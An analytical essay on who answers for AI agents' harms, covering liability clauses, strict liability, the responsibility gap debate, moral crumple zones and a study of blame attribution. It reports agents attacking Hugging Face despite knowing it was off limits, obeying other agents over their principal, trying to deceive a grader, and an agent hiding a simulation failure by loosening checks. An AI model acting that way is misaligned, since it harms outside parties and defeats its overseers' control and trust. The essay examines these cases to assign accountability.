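Legislators are trying to make AI companies answer for their agents, but some of those companies have been shifting responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a clause binds only the provider and its customer. The shopkeeper never agreed to it, so if the agent's email ruins him, he can sue either company, provided he has a legal ground. But if he wins $200,000 from the wholesale firm, the clause would make it difficult for the firm to recover a share from the provider by arguing that a flaw in the model was partly to blame. If the terms also contain an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) in the provider's favor, the provider could make the firm pay a judgment that the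 shopkeeper had won against the provider.

There is a fair argument for making the customer responsible for some mistakes. The customer chooses the task, decides which accounts the agent can use, and is often the only one who could spot a false statement about a debtor. A provider with millions of customers cannot check every email. The argument is much weaker for behaviour that comes from training. A customer cannot inspect the training or change the rewards, and may not know that an agent tends to look for ways round restrictions. A clause that also makes the customer responsible for this behaviour puts the risk on the party least able to reduce it.

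In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, stating that an unauthorised agent's access violated conditions its customers had agreed to. A shopper could thus breach Amazon's terms because of how an assistant behaved, while the assistant's maker disclaims responsibility in its own terms. The EU directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. It does not stop two businesses from dividing the cost between themselves, so a small firm that buys an AI agent still needs to read the terms.

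### Should liability depend on fault?

Under strict liability, whoever runs or makes an agent would pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful they were. Hawley's principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like this, and Krishnan describes him as pushing for strict developer liability. But liability under Hawley's bill requires knowledge and a lack of reasonable safeguards.

The best argument for strict liability comes from the treatment of human employees. A firm already pays for its clerk's wrongs even when it is not at fault, partly because it profits from his work and can insure against his mistakes. Those reasons still apply when the firm replaces the clerk with software. If firms are liable only for the wrongs of human clerks, they have an incentive to use agents whose conduct nobody has to answer for.

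Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's system, and it affects how much a company uses its agents as well as how carefully it does so. In an invented example, each run of an agent earns a company $50. One run in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage that no reasonable precaution would prevent:

expected damage per run = $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100

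Under a negligence rule, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the harm its agent does, so it keeps running the agent even though each run does $50 more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would lose $50 a run and would have to stop or find a safer design.

Opponents of strict liability object that it punishes companies for harm they could not have foreseen. If nobody could have predicted what an agent would do, making its operator pay will not make the next operator more careful. It may instead discourage small firms from using agents that do more good than harm. Opponents also argue that it is unfair to treat a company that tested its agent properly like one that did not.

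One reply is that liability here serves to compensate the victim, not to punish the firm. Somebody has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer for the business that chose to run the agent to bear it than a shopkeeper who had nothing to do with it. Whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on how precisely it is described. The firm bought an agent because it would choose its own steps, so it could have foreseen that some of those choices would hurt people, even if it could not have predicted this email to this bank. Knowing that general risk was enough for the firm to buy insurance, set a price or decide that the task was unsuitable.

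This reply is convincing for damages, within limits. A court could confine liability to the kinds of harm that make such agents risky, such as intrusions, false statements and lost data, so that an operator would not have to pay for freak consequences. The reply does not justify criminal penalties. Imprisoning an executive is punishment, which should require proof that the executive knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

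The operator is the natural first choice for strict liability, because it decides to run the agent and is easier for a victim to identify than whoever caused a flaw in training. If the fault lay in the model, the operator should be able to recover its payment from the developer, and contract terms should not prevent this when the operator could not have discovered the flaw. But many operators are individuals with little money, and MJ Rathbun's operator was also anonymous. Strict liability for such operators would do little for victims unless the law also required insurance or made the developer pay when the operator cannot.

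## Whether an unordered act by a machine leaves no one responsible

A court can make a company pay for damage that nobody there ordered or foresaw, but that does not settle whether anyone did wrong. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame when a machine chooses a harmful act by itself, because the people involved lacked control and the machine cannot deserve blame. If they are right, organisations have an incentive to give their riskiest work to machines.

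### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with the usual rule for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, which gives him control.

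According to Matthias, machines that learn while they work don't fit this rule. He imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the same reasoning to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Together, the two papers support this argument:

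1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who design, program and deploy an autonomous machine can neither control nor predict everything it chooses to do.
3. So none of them is responsible for an act that the machine chose by itself.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible.

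Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines and must find some other way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow thinks armies should not use them, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow excludes each candidate for different reasons. A programmer would be responsible if negligent, but may have been careful and warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices come from the original program. Blaming the programmer would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

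Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its own target, and the officer's order influences that choice without determining it. Sparrow concludes that at some level of autonomy, punishing the officer would be unfair.

Sparrow doesn't hold the machine responsible because he thinks nothing can be morally responsible unless people could punish it. Punishment requires suffering that others could pity, and destroying a machine causes none. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't control but can't be held fully responsible for them.

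Having a human approve every shot would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow doubts this would last. Combat may become too fast for people, an enemy can jam the link to a supervisor, and an army that did without human approval would have an advantage. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify the target.

### Where the argument fails

Premise 1 is acceptable only if the control can come before the harm, as it does for a drunk driver. With machines, that earlier control is often the decision to run them.

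Premise 2 is true, but it fits Matthias's lift better than today's AI agents. The language model inside an agent usually stays the same between releases, so its developer can test it beforehand. Changes during use are mostly to text that an operator can read, such as MJ Rathbun's personality file.

Nobody can predict each act of an agent, but a developer can estimate how often it does something harmful. Matthias considers this in a footnote and dismisses it, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But someone deciding whether to run the machine needs to know exactly this rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent breaks into an outside system in one run out of 10,000, and that the runs are independent:

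probability of at least one break-in in 20,000 runs = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

An operator who starts 20,000 runs and knows how often agents break in can foresee a break-in, even if they can't predict which agent will do it or where.

The step to premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of people. The guards at Čelebići chose to kill prisoners, and the judges still convicted the camp's commander. Sparrow could reply that the commander was responsible only for failing to stop the murders. That may be right, but then someone can also be responsible for deploying a machine carelessly or failing to stop it. Porter points out a related tension in Sparrow's claim that an officer accepts the risk of something going wrong when she sends the weapon into action, since it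 is hard to see why she would not be accountable for taking that risk.

Premise 4 is probably true of present systems, but Sparrow's example doesn't support it well. His aircraft has full knowledge of the situation and acts for reasons. Porter thinks such a machine would seem as responsible as a human pilot, and doubts that the ability to suffer matters. If the aircraft lacks real understanding, it looks more like an unreliable artillery shell, and Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for those. He uses child soldiers to argue that there are cases in between. But people usually hold the adults who recruited and armed the children responsible for what they do, and the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen in fighting.

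Premise 5 leaves out too many people, such as the OpenAI staff who let the tests continue before the attack on Hugging Face.

However, part of the gap is real. When the wholesale firm's clerk lies to the bank under a loose mandate, he and the owner share the blame. If an AI agent sends the letter instead, the owner's share stays the same and nobody bears the clerk's. This fits the definition of a gap that Porter quotes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: an agent too simple to be responsible does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did it would be. The people harmed may reasonably feel that blame for carelessness is too little for what looks like deliberate wrongdoing.

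Perhaps no one is to blame if everyone took proper care. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, society bears the cost and can spread it through taxes and insurance. An AI agent's accident could be treated the same way, but only after someone has checked that the people behind the agent were careful.

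### Do those who delegate take on the outcome?

Porter answers the gap argument with an account of delegation in which a principal starts a task, puts a delegate in her own place and authorises it to act in her name. Porter concludes that the consequences are attributable to the principal as if she had acted herself, even if she could not have foreseen them. With an autonomous system, the principals include its user, the regulators who approved it and the engineers who set its limits. Porter keeps the list manageable by counting only whoever made the final decision at each of these levels.

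Porter argues that these people can also be to blame for taking the risk. To avoid blame, they must have taken care, considered whether the risk fell unfairly on others, and had a purpose good enough to justify it. In one of her examples, a self-driving car taking a woman called Jacinta to the supermarket hits a child who has run into the road. Jacinta was not obviously negligent, but by this standard she may be to blame because she imposed the risk for her own convenience.

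That seems too strict. A careful driver also puts children at risk when she drives to buy groceries, and nobody thinks she needs a noble purpose. Porter replies that machines can fail in surprising ways and that their users have less control. These are reasons for more caution, but they don't justify blaming Jacinta if her car drives more safely than she does.

Porter's account also works poorly for acts the principal prohibited. The owner who told her clerk never to write to banks did not authorise his letter, and few people would judge her as if she had written it. OpenAI's instructions similarly prohibited the agents' shortcuts. Porter is right that choosing to run such a system creates a duty to answer for what it does, but that choice does not make every act of the system the principal's own.

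Himmelreich's objection to Sparrow, as Porter reports it, is more limited and easier to defend. A commander controls the risk that a weapon will commit an atrocity, even though she may not control whether it does. The argument fits the Hugging Face case because OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the number of agents. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether OpenAI was reckless.

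### Can someone accept the blame in advance?

Other philosophers would decide in advance who will be held responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command for a solution. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone who holds a prestigious office agree to take responsibility for a machine's acts, even if she has no other connection to them.

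An agreement of this kind can oblige someone to explain, pay or resign, but it cannot make her guilty of something she could not have prevented. An army that relied on it would be appointing a willing scapegoat. The proposal is better if the office comes with real powers. Suppose OpenAI had named one person who had to read the on-call staff's findings before any restart and could refuse permission. If that person had approved the restart of 7 July without reading them, she would have been at fault, and outsiders would have known whom to ask about it.

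Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. He is right that people rarely give up looking for someone to hold responsible. But a flexible practice can lead them to blame the wrong person, so finding someone to blame does not show that the person deserves it.

Duties must also bind organisations that would rather avoid them. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. His original paper attributed the gap mainly to how learning machines work.

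### Does the agent bear part of it?

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) would give the agent a share of responsibility but leave ultimate responsibility with the owner. He relies on Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation in which no agent can make promises on another's behalf. An agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it, so Burgess holds that an agent capable of its own decisions is responsible for them. He also imagines AI agents being treated first like artefacts, then like minors and only later like responsible individuals.

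The transcripts from OpenAI partly support this view. Several agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, then attacked it anyway. If an employee did this, it would be clear evidence of knowing wrongdoing.

Burgess mainly shows where a choice was made, but something can cause harm without deserving blame for it. A model can produce a correct sentence about a rule without understanding why the rule matters. Porter thinks present systems are not moral agents, but that a future system that learned to act for other people's sake might bear a little responsibility.

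*From coder to creator* (Matthias 2009) proposes criteria for holding a machine responsible in a purely legal sense, which are meant to avoid disputes about whether it has a mind. Victims would still face a defendant that owns nothing. It would also be dangerous for courts to subtract the machine's share of liability from what its developer or operator owes, because those are the parties who can pay and make changes.

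### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even if the people behind a machine are responsible as a group, it can be hard to say how much blame each of them deserves. In Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands, each person's part may seem too small to justify full blame. In the hardest cases, no individual had the knowledge or power to prevent the harm, although the group did.

OpenAI's account of early July suggests such a case, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and the leaders of incident response did not. Each might truthfully say they lacked something needed to prevent the attack.

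According to Porter, Thompson answers that blame depends on more than a person's causal contribution. It also depends on factors such as how much control he had and whether he could have changed the organisation's procedures. A manager who could have required staff to pass on their findings may therefore deserve more blame than an engineer who did more to cause the harm. This answer is sound, but it includes no method for adding up each person's share of the blame. If twenty people each made a small, excusable mistake, perhaps nobody deserves serious blame.

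Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, in which one person gets too much blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In what Elish calls a **moral crumple zone**, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. Jacinta's car, for example, asks her to take over just before it hits the child. She has too little time to respond, but she is formally the driver who failed to do so.

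The two problems can occur together. Investigators who cannot find out who approved a design may be tempted to blame the person who was at the controls. Sparrow has a similar worry about punishing the commanding officer, but he treats it as a reason to ban the weapon, whereas Elish's point could also be a reason to investigate its designers.

To avoid this mistake, an investigator has to ask what the person could have done with the time and information she had. OpenAI's on-call staff could easily become a crumple zone, because OpenAI has described their advice of 27 June but has not said who approved the restart. Some criticism of them is fair, since they could have advised stopping the run, but they should not also take the blame for the later decision. MJ Rathbun's operator was not a crumple zone, because they could have switched the agent off at any time.

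### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people judge such cases. British and American participants answered questions about a fictional bank robbery. In the basic story, a user tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts.

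Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party. On average, the 50 people in the first study rated the AI higher than the user for blame (78 to 45), causation (80 to 42) and foreseeability (68 to 38). They thought the losses less likely without the AI (16) than without the user (38). But they disagreed widely about how much to blame the user, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points.

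The second study varied how much the AI decided, and the third swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Each had about 160 participants, though the paper's figures for the second are slightly inconsistent (159 recruited, 162 analysed).

| Story | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
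| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

When one party set an innocent goal and the other chose the crime, participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime. They blamed a human who chose the hacking more than an AI that made the same choice, giving the human a blame rating of 94 and the AI 74. It made little difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well.

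The last two studies, also with about 160 participants each, added more parties. When the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, ratings of the user fell, even though in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the AI was split into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although his request had not changed. Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study, whose participants were on average about eight years younger, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall.

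Carro and Lagnado suggest that their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still treated humans as causes of the harm. But the gap argument is about who deserves blame, and the participants could be wrong about that. If present AI systems cannot deserve blame, an average rating of 74 for the AI is a mistake, however many people make it. It is also hard to see why describing the same software as two components should make Henry Brown deserve less blame.

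The stories also told participants who had chosen what, which is the main difficulty in real cases. That may be why the user did not become a moral crumple zone. After a real incident, people may see only a human at a keyboard and a company that denies responsibility. The ratings are better evidence of how a jury might react than of what it should decide. They also suggest that lawyers could influence jurors by how they describe the software.

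### How far an AI agent resembles a subordinate

An AI agent has discretion in roughly the way a subordinate does, because its instructions leave gaps it has to fill. But while German officers in 1914 filled the gaps in their orders with training and customs they shared with their superiors, an agent relies on habits from a training process its operator may know nothing about.

A soldier knows who outranks him, but OpenAI's agents disregarded limits set by their actual principal and followed assignments and vetoes from other agents that had no authority over them. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent that usually follows instructions will put the operator's instructions first.

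Another difference is that the agent has nothing personal at stake. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, illustrates this with an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a check, which would hide the real problem. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows her career could suffer if anyone found out. The agent may predict that the shortcut will be discovered, but it has no career or freedom to lose.

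Engineers can retrain an agent after it does something wrong, but DeBardeleben regards this as repair, not punishment. Fines and lawsuits affect an agent's behaviour only if they lead the company that pays to change how it builds or runs the agent. Agents made to fear punishment might hide faults or resist being switched off. The Hugging Face case supports this concern, because many of the agents responded to the prospect of a strict grader by looking for ways to deceive it.

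A fault in a model is more widespread than a fault in one soldier, because all the agents running on that model share its tendencies, although their tasks and notes may differ. If one copy escapes from a test, everyone who runs the others has been warned, provided they hear about it. But retraining can correct every future copy, while punishing one soldier at best deters some of the others.

Finally, an investigator can restore an AI agent's original files and run the same model through the situation hundreds of times, with and without a suspected order. Nobody could send Hentsch back to Mareuil with clearer instructions to see whether he would still order a retreat.

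Suppose an investigator had been able to rerun MJ Rathbun with and without an order to attack, and it published a personal attack in 80 per cent of runs with the order and 2 per cent of runs without it. The attack would be 40 times as likely if there was an order. If the investigator had put the odds of an order at 1 to 20 before taking the attack into account, they would rise to 2 to 1. If the agent had attacked in 60 per cent of runs without an order, the odds would rise only to 1 to 15. But that result would count against the operator in another way, because it would show that the configuration was dangerous and that a few trial runs would have revealed the danger.

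Such tests require the exact model, files and inputs, as well as realistic surroundings. Rathbun's operator deleted the machine, so nobody can now run a proper test in that case. It would also be hard to recreate a message board with 1,200 agents. Even a perfect test gives only the probability of the act with and without an order, so investigators still need other evidence to judge how likely it was that someone gave one.

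### What carries over from command responsibility

These differences affect how far the law on military commanders could serve as a model for people who run AI agents.

| Element | Does it carry over to AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Effective control | Yes, since an operator can usually stop an agent at once, while the developer controls its training |
| Knowledge or warning signs | Yes, and reports about one copy are warnings about the others |
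| Duty to prevent and stop harm | Yes |
| Duty to punish | No, but a duty to correct the model, keep the transcripts and report the incident could replace it |
| A crime by the subordinate | No, because software cannot commit one |

Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines mainly because a machine commits no crime. Some lawyers think a commander is guilty of his subordinates' crimes, and on that view a machine's operator has nothing to be guilty of. But if a commander is guilty of failing in his own duty, the doctrine can extend to machines, since it needs only a serious harm that the operator should have prevented. The German offence of failing to supervise subordinates would be a better model than murder.

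Someone would also have to decide whether operators should meet the military standard or the more lenient one for civilian superiors. Although a software company is a civilian organisation, the operator of an AI agent can supervise it more closely than most civilian employers can supervise their staff. The operator can record every command the agent gives and switch the agent off without a hearing. So it is fair to expect operators to know what their agents are doing, and to hold it against them if they chose not to look.
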